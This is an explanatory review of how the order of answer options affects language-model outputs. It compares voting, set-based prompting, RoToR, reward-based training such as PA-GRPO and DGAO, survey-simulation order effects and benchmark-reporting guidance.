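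Voting can also make answers steadier without making them much more accurate. If the vote always uses the same set of orders, the flip rate is zero by construction, yet accuracy here rose by less than two points. Doubling the number of orders from three to six did not help. If the model picks the wrong option in most orders, adding votes makes that option more certain to win.

Paruchuri and colleagues also had the model rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering. This resembles the scratch space in the theorem by Alur and colleagues, where a model can restore a list's order if it has room to write it out. On medical questions with reordered passages, rewriting cut Gemini Pro's flip rate from 30% to 18% but raised Gemini Flash's from 26% to 30%. On maths questions with pictures, the flip rates stayed at 29% for Pro and 35% for Flash.

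These tests used only 50 or 100 questions each, so small differences mean little. But combining the rewriting with a step that reconciled several passes clearly made the results worse. On the medical questions, the flip rate rose again to 29% for Pro and 40% for Flash.

A longer reasoning limit barely changed the flip rates on MMLU-Pro, but on the harder medical questions, raising the limit from 1,000 to 24,000 tokens lowered Pro's flip rate from 41% to 28%.

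Prompting a model to reason before answering can make its answers steadier without making them more accurate. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* reports a test in which Llama-3.1-8B judged pairs of chat replies from MT-Bench. Prompting it to reason first raised the share of verdicts that were the same in both orders from 25.2% to 68.2%, and accuracy rose from 59.6% to 68.7%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, reasoning also made the answers agree more across orders, but accuracy fell from 27.3% to 24.5%, about what guessing would give.

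Asking a model to ignore the order has very little effect. Chu and colleagues added "please do not consider the order of text when answering" to prompts for Llama-3.2-3B. Across five tasks, neither accuracy nor consistency changed by more than 0.4 points.

### Hiding the order from the model

Set-based prompting, a method from McIlroy-Young and colleagues, removes information about the list's order before the model can use it. It changes how a transformer processes the list in two ways and requires no retraining.

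The first change is to the position numbers that a transformer attaches to its tokens. Set-based prompting starts every option at the same number instead of counting continuously through the whole prompt. If the question occupies positions 1 to 12, the options lead, tin, zinc and aluminium all begin at position 13, and the text after the list continues from the end of the longest option.

The second change is to the attention mask, which determines what each token can draw on. A token inside an option can draw on the question and on earlier tokens of the same option, but not on the other options. Text after the list can draw on everything before it.

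With both changes, the model computes its representation of lead from only the question and lead itself, so moving lead in the list doesn't change that representation. A token after the list combines the options in a weighted sum. The weights depend on the options' content and position numbers, which stay the same when the options are reordered, and the order of terms doesn't affect a sum. McIlroy-Young and colleagues use this to prove that the output can't depend on the order of the options. The method therefore achieves equal probability, although rounding on real hardware could still cause tiny differences.

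The guarantee covers moving whole blocks of text. If the letter A is part of the block for "lead", giving that letter to "tin" instead creates a new input, and the model may respond differently. Removing label bias as well requires leaving the letters out of the prompt.

These changes reduce accuracy because the model can no longer take one option into account while reading another, and it receives position numbers in a pattern that was absent from its training. According to McIlroy-Young and colleagues, the effect on accuracy is small and usually within the range that ordinary reordering produces in the same model. The changes require access to the model's internal computation, so a customer who reaches a model only through a company's servers can't make them.

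Related changes can do more damage. Chu and colleagues tested PINE, another method that alters attention and reassigns positions, on a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, reordering worked examples or retrieved documents. Over five tasks, PINE lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points. It also lowered consistency, which it is mainly meant to improve, by 6 to 8 points.

Set-LLM, which Egressy and Stühmer proposed in 2025, builds order independence into the model and then trains the model. According to Chu and colleagues, it replaces the usual position numbers and causal mask with versions made for sets, so reordering the options doesn't change the output. Unlike set-based prompting, Set-LLM lets the model adapt to the unusual inputs through training, but this takes considerable extra computation.

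With either design, if the software always takes the most probable option, the answer to each question is either right in every order or wrong in every order. The share of questions answered correctly depends on what the model knows.

### Fine-tuning on reordered copies

A developer can also train a model, without changing its design, on the same material in many orders, always with the correct answer as the target, to try to make its answers right in every order. Chu and colleagues tested this with three small models and five tasks. They took 2,000 training questions per task, shuffled the documents or worked examples in each prompt into eight orders, and fine-tuned on all 16,000 copies. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the 2,000 originals.

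They measured three things over eight orders of each test question. Accuracy is the average over all orders. Consistency is the share of the eight answers that agree with the most common one. What they call the overconfidence rate is the share that goes to the most common wrong answer. These are their results for Llama-3.2-3B on two sets of questions about documents and one of school maths:

| Task and training data | Accuracy | Consistency | Most common wrong answer |
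|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA, originals | 58.7% | 81.2% | 25.9% |
| SearchQA, reordered copies | 56.3% | 86.5% | 33.5% |
| SQuAD, originals | 73.7% | 89.0% | 18.5% |
| SQuAD, reordered copies | 58.1% | 82.6% | 29.2% |
| GSM8K, originals | 22.9% | 56.8% | 37.6% |
| GSM8K, reordered copies | 14.4% | 58.0% | 46.9% |

Training on reordered copies raised consistency in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and task but lowered accuracy in 14. The share of responses giving the most common wrong answer rose in all 15, so much of the added consistency came from repeating the same mistakes.

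Whether the reordering caused this is less clear. All the models made three passes through their training data, so those given eight copies of each question trained on eight times as many examples. Chu and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted, memorising the training answers at the expense of general ability. Fine-tuning on eight identical copies of each question would show how much of the loss comes from the extra training alone.

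### Rewarding agreement between orders

Reinforcement learning doesn't give the model an answer to copy. The model writes its own answers, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. A common version, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares each reward with the average for that question:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the developer treats two orders of the same list as separate questions, this formula does not penalise a model for choosing tin in one and lead in the other.

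PA-GRPO, from March 2026, puts the answers to all the orders into one group. For a four-option question, it uses the four rotations and the reverse of the original list, with several answers to each. Every answer then receives

reward = r_acc + r_len + r_fmt + λ × r_con

The term r_acc is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The small terms r_len (±0.1) and r_fmt (±0.3) concern length and format. The agreement term r_con is +1 if the answer matches the most common option in the group, and −1 if it doesn't or if two options tie for most common. When the model judges a pair of replies, r_con is +1 if the corresponding answers in the two possible orders name the same reply.

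The weight λ determines how much agreement counts against correctness. At λ = 1, the setting that the researchers chose, the totals without the two small terms are:

| Answer | r_acc | r_con | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and most common | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Right but not most common | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong but most common | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Wrong and not most common | −1 | −1 | −2 |

A wrong answer that most of the group shares therefore gets the same reward as a right answer in the minority. Suppose the model answers the metals question ten times across the five orders, giving lead five times, tin three times and zinc twice. The rewards are 0 for lead, 0 for tin and −2 for zinc, with a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Lead and tin both have an advantage of +0.5, so training reinforces lead, which is wrong, as strongly as tin, which is right. With λ = 2, the reward would be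 1 for lead and −1 for tin, and training would push the model towards lead.

The choice of λ made little difference. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* reports that Llama-3.1-8B reached 32.1% accuracy on GPQA at λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and 31.4% at λ = 2. This may be because the most common answer to a training question was usually right, so the two parts of the reward rarely conflicted.

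The results for model judges show whether the steadier verdicts were right, because each judge saw every pair of replies in both orders. Subtracting the share of pairs that it got right in both orders from the share on which it was consistent leaves the pairs it got wrong in both. For Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench and on RewardBench, another set of reply pairs, this gives:

| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench: right in both orders | Wrong in both | Verdict changes | RewardBench: right in both orders | Wrong in both | Verdict changes |
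|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct verdict | 22.2% | 3.0% | 74.8% | 26.2% | 5.3% | 68.5% |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 58.0% | 10.2% | 31.8% | 54.8% | 21.4% | 23.8% |
| After GRPO | 65.4% | 15.2% | 19.4% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 23.1% |
| After PA-GRPO, reasoning first | 71.7% | 16.3% | 12.0% | 62.3% | 20.4% | 17.3% |

The paper's main results compare the trained model, which reasons before answering, with an untrained one that doesn't. Prompting the untrained model to reason produces much of the apparent improvement, as the second row shows.

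Compared with ordinary GRPO, PA-GRPO made more verdicts steady on both MT-Bench and RewardBench. On MT-Bench, the share of verdicts that were right in both orders rose by 6.3 points, and the share that were wrong in both rose by 1.1. On RewardBench, the increases were 0.8 and 5.0 points. Averaged over all three models and four sets of reply pairs, they were 3.4 and 0.6 points. This is a better ratio than the reversal product achieved, as one would expect from a method that uses the correct answers in training, but the RewardBench result shows that the average doesn't hold for every task.

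Results on exam questions were similar. On GPQA, Qwen3-8B's accuracy over all 24 orders was 32.5% before training, 40.4% after GRPO and 42.3% after PA-GRPO. On average, the option it chose most often for each question made up 48.2% of its answers before training, 63.2% after GRPO and 72.4% after PA-GRPO. Grouping the orders together, as PA-GRPO does, therefore raised this measure of steadiness by 9.2 percentage points over GRPO, but accuracy by only 1.9.

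Some of the steadiness depended on the kind of reordering used in training, where the letters stayed in their usual places and the options moved between them. On the PreferenceBench set, the trained Llama gave the same verdict 87.2% of the time under this kind of reordering. The figure was 62.8% when the researchers changed only the letters, and 66.9% when they moved the replies together with their letters.

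### When the reward for stability cancels out

DGAO, which Chu and colleagues presented in May 2026, also uses rewards but defines them differently. It takes a batch of M questions in N orders each, and the model answers every prompt once. The reward R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let G be the mean reward for one question over its N orders, and b the mean over the whole batch. The method computes two advantages and mixes them with a weight α:

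A_group = G − b

A_ind = R − G

A = α × A_group + (1 − α) × A_ind

The paper describes the first as a reward for stability and the second as a reward for accuracy, but G measures only how often the model is right, not whether its answers agree. If the model wrongly answers lead in all eight orders, G is 0, just as it is when the wrong answers are a mixture of lead, zinc and aluminium. The method therefore treats fairness as being right in every order.

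Chu and colleagues used α = 1/2 in their main experiments. At this value, the question's own mean cancels:

A = ½(G − b) + ½(R − G) = ½(R − b)

This leaves half the difference between an answer's reward and the batch mean. The algorithm then divides by the standard deviation of A over the batch, which is half the standard deviation of R, so the factor of ½ also cancels.

Take a batch of two questions in eight orders. The model is right in six orders of the first and two orders of the second, so b = 0.5:

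| Answer | A_group | A_ind | A at α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, first question | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Right, second question | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Wrong, first question | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, second question | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

In the main experiments, DGAO simply rewarded correct answers on shuffled prompts. It reinforced every correct answer equally, regardless of how the model did on the question's other orders. Any gain in stability must come from learning to answer correctly in more orders, or from the fine-tuning on half of the reordered copies that preceded the reinforcement learning.

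This simple reward still did better than fine-tuning on all the reordered copies. Compared with fine-tuning on the originals, accuracy rose in all 15 combinations of model and task, and consistency rose in 14. The gains were mostly small, with medians of 0.7 points for accuracy and 0.4 for consistency. The largest were on SearchQA, where Llama-3.2-3B gained 3.8 points in accuracy and 3.5 in consistency. The share of responses that gave the most common wrong answer fell in 14 of the 15 cases, whereas it rose with fine-tuning on reordered copies.

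For one of the small models, training took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Running the trained model takes no more computation than before, whereas rotation averaging and voting need several calls for every question.

At other values of α, the question's mean does matter. Above 1/2, an answer earns more if the model also did well on the same question in other orders. Chu and colleagues varied α for Llama-3.2-3B on SearchQA:

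| α | Accuracy | Consistency | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0% | 80.3% | 25.5% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 84.7% | 25.4% |
| 0.6 | 62.5% | 85.1% | 25.7% |
| 0.8 | 59.8% | 87.5% | 26.4% |
| 1 | 57.8% | 80.4% | 26.2% |

Consistency was highest at α = 0.8, where accuracy was 2.7 points lower than at α = 0.5. Accuracy and consistency both fell at α = 1, where all eight answers to a question receive the same advantage, right or wrong, so training can't favour the right ones.

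## Should a model standing in for survey respondents show order effects?

People's survey answers also depend on the order of the options. Researchers now use language models to generate survey answers, either to test a questionnaire before people see it or to replace some respondents. A model meant to imitate people may do so poorly if its answers never change with the order.

### How people respond to the order of a list

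Survey respondents tend to favour early options when they read the list and late options when they hear it, according to earlier research summarised in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025). One explanation is that respondents often settle for a satisfactory answer instead of weighing every option. A reader who does this may stop near the top of the list. A listener has to wait for the interviewer to finish, and by then the last options are the easiest to remember.

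These effects are usually small. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a study of how well models represent different groups of people, calls them "generally modest". *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of models' cultural values, cites a dissenting argument that primacy in self-report questionnaires hardly matters in practice.

Survey researchers normally give one order to half of the respondents and another to the rest, so a human order effect is a difference between two groups' percentages. Because each person sees only one order, the effect doesn't show how many people would have changed their answer, and we can't compare it with a model's flip rate. For a fair comparison, we have to calculate the same difference for the model.

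### Early tests of whether models behave like people

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, took 271 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys and reversed the order of the answer options. They collected 50 answers to each version from nine models, including versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. They compared the results with the primacy effect in written surveys, where people tend to favor options listed first. By their count, four models showed the same effect, three showed the opposite effect, and two showed no significant change.

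The direction of these results is uncertain because of how the paper defines its score:

score = number of "d" answers to the reversed list − number of "a" answers to the original list

In a four-option question, the option lettered "a" in the original list is lettered "d" in the reversed one. If the score uses the letters the model saw, a positive score means that this option did better in last place, which is a recency effect. However, the paper counts positive scores as human-like. An appendix says that the researchers converted the reversed answers back to the original order, but in that case the score's two terms count different options.

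The same study also scrambled the middle letters of words in the questions, which people can usually read without changing their answers. Scrambling raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 16.0, while reversing the options had no significant effect (−2.7). People are also less affected by changes to a question when they are confident of their opinion, but the nine models showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

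Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The models leaned towards the answer lettered A, and according to Didenko and colleagues, this persisted when the options were in random order. This makes it label bias, which differs from a reader's tendency to stop reading near the top of the list.

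After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for order and labels, the models' answers moved towards equal shares for every option and were more evenly spread than those of any human population in the comparison. Averaging over balanced orders can mislead, because it makes a model that always answers A look like an evenly divided public.

### The World Values Survey test

In July 2025, Rupprecht and colleagues published a larger test using 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They made ten kinds of change to the questions or answer options, such as adding typing errors, removing "Don't know" and reversing the list. Nine models answered every version 25 times, for 167,400 simulated interviews in total. The models answered without playing an imaginary person.

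Rupprecht and colleagues found recency effects in all nine models, although they had expected primacy effects. They compared how often a model chose the same option, such as "Very important", when it came first and when it came last. Moving the option from first to last raised its share of answers by 5% to 2,027%, depending on the model. The largest increase was for Llama-3.1-8B, which chose these options about 21 times as often when they came last.

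The paper compares this to how people answer oral surveys. But the models received written text, and people who read a list tend to favour the options at the top. Even if listeners are the right comparison, a 21-fold increase is far from modest.

The reversal also moved "Don't know" from the end of the list to the start. Llama-3.1-8B often gave "Don't know" or an invalid answer, so some of the increase may have come from the model choosing "Don't know" less often after the move. The larger models were steadier. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same distribution of answers after the reversal on 69% of questions and Llama-3.3-70B on 50%, while Llama-3.2-1B did so on none.

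### Tests from 2026

The 2026 studies are narrower, and some still rely on the early results. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which tests decision models as survey respondents, cites both the drift towards equal shares and the lack of human-like biases.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* also found a recency effect in the small model Phi-3-mini. Reversing the response scale changed the average answer by about 0.20 on a normalised scale, and answers shifted towards later options in every group the model imitated. The effect was similar whether the researchers described the group in the prompt or used a version of the model trained to speak for it, so they attribute the effect to the underlying model.

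If order shifts every group equally, comparisons between groups can still be right. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), an October study, suggests that this doesn't always hold. It had models answer as older and younger Europeans and measured the gap in loneliness between them:

| Model | Gap with the usual order | Gap with the order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 1.000 | 1.333 |
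| DeepSeek | −0.167 | −0.500 |
| Terra | 0.500 | −1.667 |

For Terra, reversing the options changed which age group appeared lonelier. The paper treats these figures as a diagnostic check, not as precise estimates, so the effect sizes may not be reliable. But a researcher who ran only one order would not have seen that the result depended on it.

Models can also show an order effect where people show none. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a 2019 experiment with scenarios about men, women and their professions, varying which sex came first. Order explained 0.2% of the variation in people's answers that other factors left unexplained, which was not significant. The figure was 11.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.9% for GPT-4o. The size of the effect also depended heavily on the profession for both models, but not for people.

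A model's answers should at least depend more on the person it is imitating than on the format of the questionnaire. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave two personality tests to 13 small open models playing five different people. They varied details that should not matter, such as whether the answer options were labelled 1 to 5 or A to E. On a substantial share of the test items, these details explained more of the variation in answers than the person being played did. The study didn't reverse the order of the scale, so any order effects would add to the format effects it measured.

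### Should an agreement scale keep its usual order?

Answer options such as the metals in a quiz question can go in any order, but a scale from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly" has a natural one. Only two of the 120 possible orders of a five-point scale run steadily from one end to the other. People rarely see the other 118, and these may confuse a model too.

Researchers disagree about what to do with such scales. Didenko and colleagues recommend balancing the orders, as survey researchers do with people. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reverses the scale for half of the answers. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) gives the same short scenarios to people and models. It keeps the wording close to the human survey but shows the models the scale in both directions.

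Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, an October study, defend keeping the conventional order, from agreement to disagreement. They weren't simulating a survey. They had a model write an argument for a given position on a debate topic, then had the same model read the argument and identify the position on a five-point scale. With GPT-4o-mini and 112 topics, they also checked two alternatives:

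| Order of the scale | Positions correctly recovered |
|---|---|
| Agreement to disagreement | 57.0% |
| Disagreement to agreement | 58.4% |
| Average over five random shuffles | 56.9% |

Order made little difference to this total, but as in the exam studies, individual answers can change while the total stays steady. The task also has a right answer, which the model can find in the text. Order could have more influence on an opinion question, which gives the model less information to base its answer on.

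Even "reversing the scale" can mean two different things:

| Original list | Numbers move with the wording | Numbers stay in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Agree | 3 Disagree | 1 Disagree |
| 2 Neutral | 2 Neutral | 2 Neutral |
| 3 Disagree | 1 Agree | 3 Agree |

The loneliness study used the method in the middle column, and *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* used the one on the right. If a model always answers 3, the middle method records "Disagree" in both orders, so a bias toward the number looks like a firm opinion. The right-hand method records "Disagree" once and "Agree" once, which reveals the bias but doesn't show whether the number or the position caused it. Rupprecht and colleagues' table of examples shows the numbers moving with the wording, as in the middle column, but their text describes the numbers staying in place, as in the right column.

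Neither method moves the neutral answer from the middle of the scale, so a model that always picks the middle position will seem to have no opinion. Averaging over the two directions won't correct this. The problem may be common. When Rupprecht and colleagues offered 11 answers, every model except the smallest chose the middle one significantly more often than any other.

### People and model agents choosing songs

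*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) reported a case where people had a stronger position bias than models. The study adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose unfamiliar songs to hear and download. In the new version, 13 models each played 1,440 people with different ages, countries and musical tastes. Every simulated person saw 48 song titles in random order and picked four to examine.

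Most models, including GPT-4o, chose titles from every position in the list about equally often. Only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini showed a modest preference for early titles. People in the original experiment favoured early titles much more strongly, probably because few had the patience to consider all 48.

The comparison is rough because the people and the models were given different songs, and the people could listen to as many as they liked, while the models had to pick exactly four and then read the lyrics. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human data as a qualitative benchmark. An even spread also doesn't show that each simulated person would pick the same songs from a reshuffled list.

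Still, the missing bias could matter to a company using models to predict what people will play. If a website lists songs by popularity, people's preference for the top of the list gives popular songs a further advantage. Models without that preference would not reproduce this effect. They might still make popular songs more popular, because the models in this experiment were generally more influenced than people by how many others had recommended a song.

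### What would count as a match?

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers check simulated participants, describes tests that compare both the direction and the strength of a bias with human experiments. Suppose that 40% of people choose an option when it is first in a written list and 35% when it is last. Here are three imaginary models:

| | Option first | Option last | Effect of moving it to the end | Average |
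|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 35% | −5 points | 37.5% |
| No order effect | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 | 37.5% |
| Strong recency | 20% | 55% | +35 points | 37.5% |
| Strong primacy | 70% | 5% | −65 points | 37.5% |

All three models match the human average once the researcher averages over both orders. That may be enough for a pollster who wants to know what people think, since the human order effect is also an error for that purpose. However, none of the models correctly predicts how people's answers will change if the questionnaire lists the options in reverse. The last model's order effect is in the right direction but 13 times too large.

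A model can also give opinions similar to people's without showing similar order effects. In Tjuatja and colleagues' tests, two versions of GPT-3.5 matched the answers of Pew's respondents almost equally well but reacted very differently from each other when the questions changed.

Testing whether a model's order effect matches people's on a single question takes many answers. With 1,000 people per version, the 5-point difference in the table has a margin of error of about 4 points. With 50 answers per version, as Tjuatja and colleagues collected, the margin is about 19 points, and with 25, as Rupprecht and colleagues collected, it is about 27 points. Those studies could detect an average effect over many questions, but they could not show whether a model has a modest effect on the same questions as people.

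Researchers have a more exact test for question order. In a 1997 Gallup poll, half of the respondents answered a question about Bill Clinton before one about Al Gore, and the other half answered them in the opposite order. The order changed the answers, but human responses to such pairs tend to follow a rule called the QQ equality, under which the share of people who answer yes to both or no to both is the same in either order. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) proposes testing models against this rule. A model with no order effect also satisfies the rule, so a tester has to check for the effect too.

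A model would also need to show order effects on the same kinds of question as people do. GPT-4o did not in two of the 2026 studies. It had a large order effect in the scenarios about professions, where people had no significant one, but no clear position bias among the 48 songs, where people had a strong one. Adding a fixed preference for early options to its answers would not fix both mismatches.

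## Should the answer be the same in every order?

Most users have good reason to want the same answer in every order. The order in which someone typed the four metals has nothing to do with their melting points, so it can't justify a model answering tin to one list and lead to another. A researcher who uses a model to imitate survey respondents, however, may want its answers to depend on the order.

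In *A model of choice from lists*, the economists Rubinstein and Salant (2006) study rules that pick one item from every possible list. They call a rule order-invariant if rearranging a list never changes the item it picks. Anyone who ranks all the items without ties and always takes the best meets this condition. So, chance aside, a model whose choice changes with the order is not picking the best option by any single strict ranking.

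Neither users nor the people being ranked can usually control the order. Paruchuri and colleagues point out that in real products, the order comes from search programs, from software that lists tools for an agent, or from the design of a medical or consumer app. The user may never see the list. An update to the search program can change a model's answers even though the evidence and the model stay the same.

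This argument shows only that an arbitrary order is no reason to change an answer. It doesn't establish which answer is right, and it doesn't apply when the order isn't arbitrary.

### What NIST asks of evaluators

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is voluntary and mainly for technical staff who test AI systems. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results.

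Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes a warning that an analysis may not account for prompt format, although "variations in these factors may introduce random or systematic variations". It also refers to the draft's sections on sensitivity analysis, which means repeating a test under changed conditions, and on qualifying the claims evaluators make from their results.

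Paruchuri and colleagues cite the draft to support their demand that benchmarks qualify the assumption that order is irrelevant. The passages they quote give only general advice and don't mention the order of options. The demand is a reasonable way to apply that advice, but an evaluator could follow the quoted passages without reordering a list.

The Princeton researchers want the final version to also recommend running each task several times and changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the fields in a data file. In their tests of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

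In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of ten governments and government bodies, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance for outside testers that builds on NIST's draft. It recommends checking graders for bias and making test conditions resemble real use. Both recommendations apply to order. A model judge that tends to prefer the first reply is a biased grader, and a test with one fixed order is unrealistic if users' lists arrive in many different orders.

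Paruchuri and colleagues propose that developers publish flip rates alongside accuracy. None of the model cards they checked (the public documents that describe a model) reported a flip rate. They would have developers report the same-order control as well. Developers would also need to state the number of orders and the set of questions used.

Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, note that people mostly rank and choose models by average accuracy. That average can stay the same even when reordering changes many answers, so a published flip rate would give readers information they now lack. But a low flip rate is good only if the model should have given the same answer in every order.

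### When the order carries information

The answer should sometimes change with the order. Phrases such as "none of the above" and "the second image" refer to positions, so a model that gave the same answer in every order would be ignoring part of the question. Rewording often removes the problem, since "none of these metals" and "the image of the left lung" mean the same in any order.

Search results are a harder case. Rubinstein and Salant use them as an example of a list in which position is evidence of quality, because the search program sorts results by estimated relevance. A reader who can't tell two results apart by their text has a reason to prefer the higher one.

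Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *RoToR*, provide figures that let us estimate what that information is worth. They gave models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and moved that document through five positions. RoToR is their method for making an existing model order-invariant. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Position of the useful document | First | Fifth | Tenth | 15th | Last |
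|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 54.8 | 52.6 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RoToR | 61.4 | 59.8 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 59.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, ordinary | 72.5 | 58.5 | 56.1 | 56.0 | 58.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, RoToR | 62.6 | 62.9 | 62.7 | 63.0 | 62.7 |

Making Llama order-invariant with RoToR improved its results at every position. Qwen gained about five points when the useful document was further down but lost ten when it came first.

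Which version of Qwen is better therefore depends on the search program. Suppose the program puts the useful document first with probability p and otherwise spreads it evenly over the other four positions, where ordinary Qwen averages 57.2%. The two versions do equally well when

72.5p + 57.2(1 − p) = 62.8

which gives p ≈ 0.37. If the program puts the useful document first more often than that, the model with the position bias gives more right answers.

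The software could instead write each document's rank or relevance score beside it, so that the model doesn't have to rely on position. That information would then move with the document, and shuffling the documents should leave the answer unchanged. These tests don't show whether Qwen would use a written rank as well as it uses position.

### How RoToR works

Unlike set-based prompting, RoToR lets a model take one option into account while it reads another. It first sorts the options by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, and then treats the sorted list as a circle. When the model processes an option, RoToR assigns position numbers as if that option came last, so the option can draw on all the others:

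| Text that the model is processing | Order that RoToR gives it |
|---|---|
| aluminium | lead, tin, zinc, aluminium |
| lead | tin, zinc, aluminium, lead |
| tin | zinc, aluminium, lead, tin |
| zinc | aluminium, lead, tin, zinc |
| everything after the list | aluminium, lead, tin, zinc |

None of these orders depends on the one the user typed, so the output can't depend on it either. The method needs no training, but it needs access to the model's internal computation.

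PINE also reassigns position numbers, but it sorts the options by their similarity to the text that the model is processing and repeats the sorting throughout the network. Yoon and colleagues found that, with 30 documents, only about 17 of the similarity values were distinct on average. PINE then had no reliable way to order the tied documents, so their order in the prompt could affect the result again. With RoToR, two items tie only if their texts are identical. RoToR also ran 43% faster than PINE on these lists in total time.

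RoToR still uses an arbitrary order, but the developer chooses it instead of the user. When Yoon and colleagues reversed the sorting rule, Llama's scores on lists of 30 documents fell by about 1.4 points. Reshuffling the input would not reveal this effect, because RoToR would sort the documents back into the same order, as software does when it alphabetizes an employer's list.

### Choosing between two versions of a model

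Exams such as MMLU mix ordinary options with ones like "none of the above". Yoon and colleagues therefore run both the ordinary model and the RoToR version on every question, and compare how much probability each gives to its favourite label. The ordinary model's answer wins if

its highest probability + 0.2 > the RoToR version's highest probability

The researchers call this method selective routing. It adds 0.2 to the probability of the ordinary model's answer, then compares the total with the probability of the RoToR version's answer and uses the answer with the higher number. Suppose the ordinary model chooses "none of the above" with a probability of 55%, and the RoToR version chooses tin with 70%. The final answer is "none of the above", because the added 0.2 raises 55% to 75%. If the RoToR version had given tin 80%, the final answer would have been tin. The researchers chose 0.2 by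 trying different values on a separate set of questions.

These are the results on MMLU for Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns cover all 23 orders other than the original:

| Version | Original order | Reversed | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 68.3% | 64.8% | 65.5% | 1.0 |
| Set-based prompting | 31.1% | 33.0% | 31.6% | 0.8 |
| RoToR | 63.2% | 62.6% | 62.8% | 0.7 |
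| RoToR with routing | 68.5% | 65.1% | 65.7% | 0.9 |
| Right if either version is right | 75.0% | 71.9% | 72.7% | 1.0 |

RoToR reduced the accuracy gap between the original and reversed lists from 3.5 points to 0.6, but lowered accuracy on both. The remaining gap may come from the letters, since moving an option gives it a new letter. Adding routing recovered the accuracy, but the gap returned to 3.4 points. Yoon and colleagues describe the combination as more stable across orders, though its standard deviation was only a tenth of a point lower. The gains were also small or absent with the two Qwen models they tested.

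The weak result isn't surprising, because a model's confidence is poor evidence of whether the order matters. A model may give an answer with high confidence and still change it when the list is reversed. Judging by the last row of the table, a better way of choosing could add up to seven points, but that row counts a question as right whenever either version is right, which requires the answer key. A simple search for phrases such as "all of the above" would at least look for what makes the order relevant.

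Set-based prompting did far worse here than in McIlroy-Young and colleagues' report, which found only a small loss of accuracy on the models they tested. On Llama-3.1-8B, it left accuracy only a few points above the 25% expected from guessing, which is too low for a guarantee of the same answer in every order to be of much use.

### Steady mistakes

A developer could reduce a flip rate to zero by making the model always choose the option whose text comes first alphabetically. Less extreme methods also turn some changing answers into consistent mistakes, as the reversal product did. This is a good reason not to train for invariance alone. A change of answer may also be more useful as a warning than as a fault to remove.

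A model might answer 100 questions with the options in two different orders and be right in both orders on 60, wrong in both on 10, and right in only one on 30. If a developer then makes the model give the same answer in both orders on those 30, it might settle on the right option for 18 and a wrong one for 12. This is roughly the split that Ok and colleagues found with the reversal product.

| Questions with a right final answer | Before | After |
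|---|---|---|
| The user asks once, in a random order | 75 | 78 |
| The user asks in both orders, and an expert settles every disagreement correctly | 90 | 78 |

When a developer makes a model give the same answer in both orders, a user who asks only once gets three more right answers on average. A user with access to an expert, however, gets 12 fewer, because the model no longer disagrees with itself on the questions it gets wrong, and that disagreement would have shown the user which ones to take to the expert. Agreement between the two orders is then weaker evidence that the answer is right.

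However, consistent mistakes can be better than inconsistent ones. The Princeton University researchers compare two AI agents with the same accuracy, one that always fails on the same tasks and one that fails on different tasks each time. A developer can find and fix the first agent's failures much more easily. The same is true of a model that always chooses lead in the metals question, as long as someone has the answer key. This doesn't help a user who asks the question because she doesn't know the answer.

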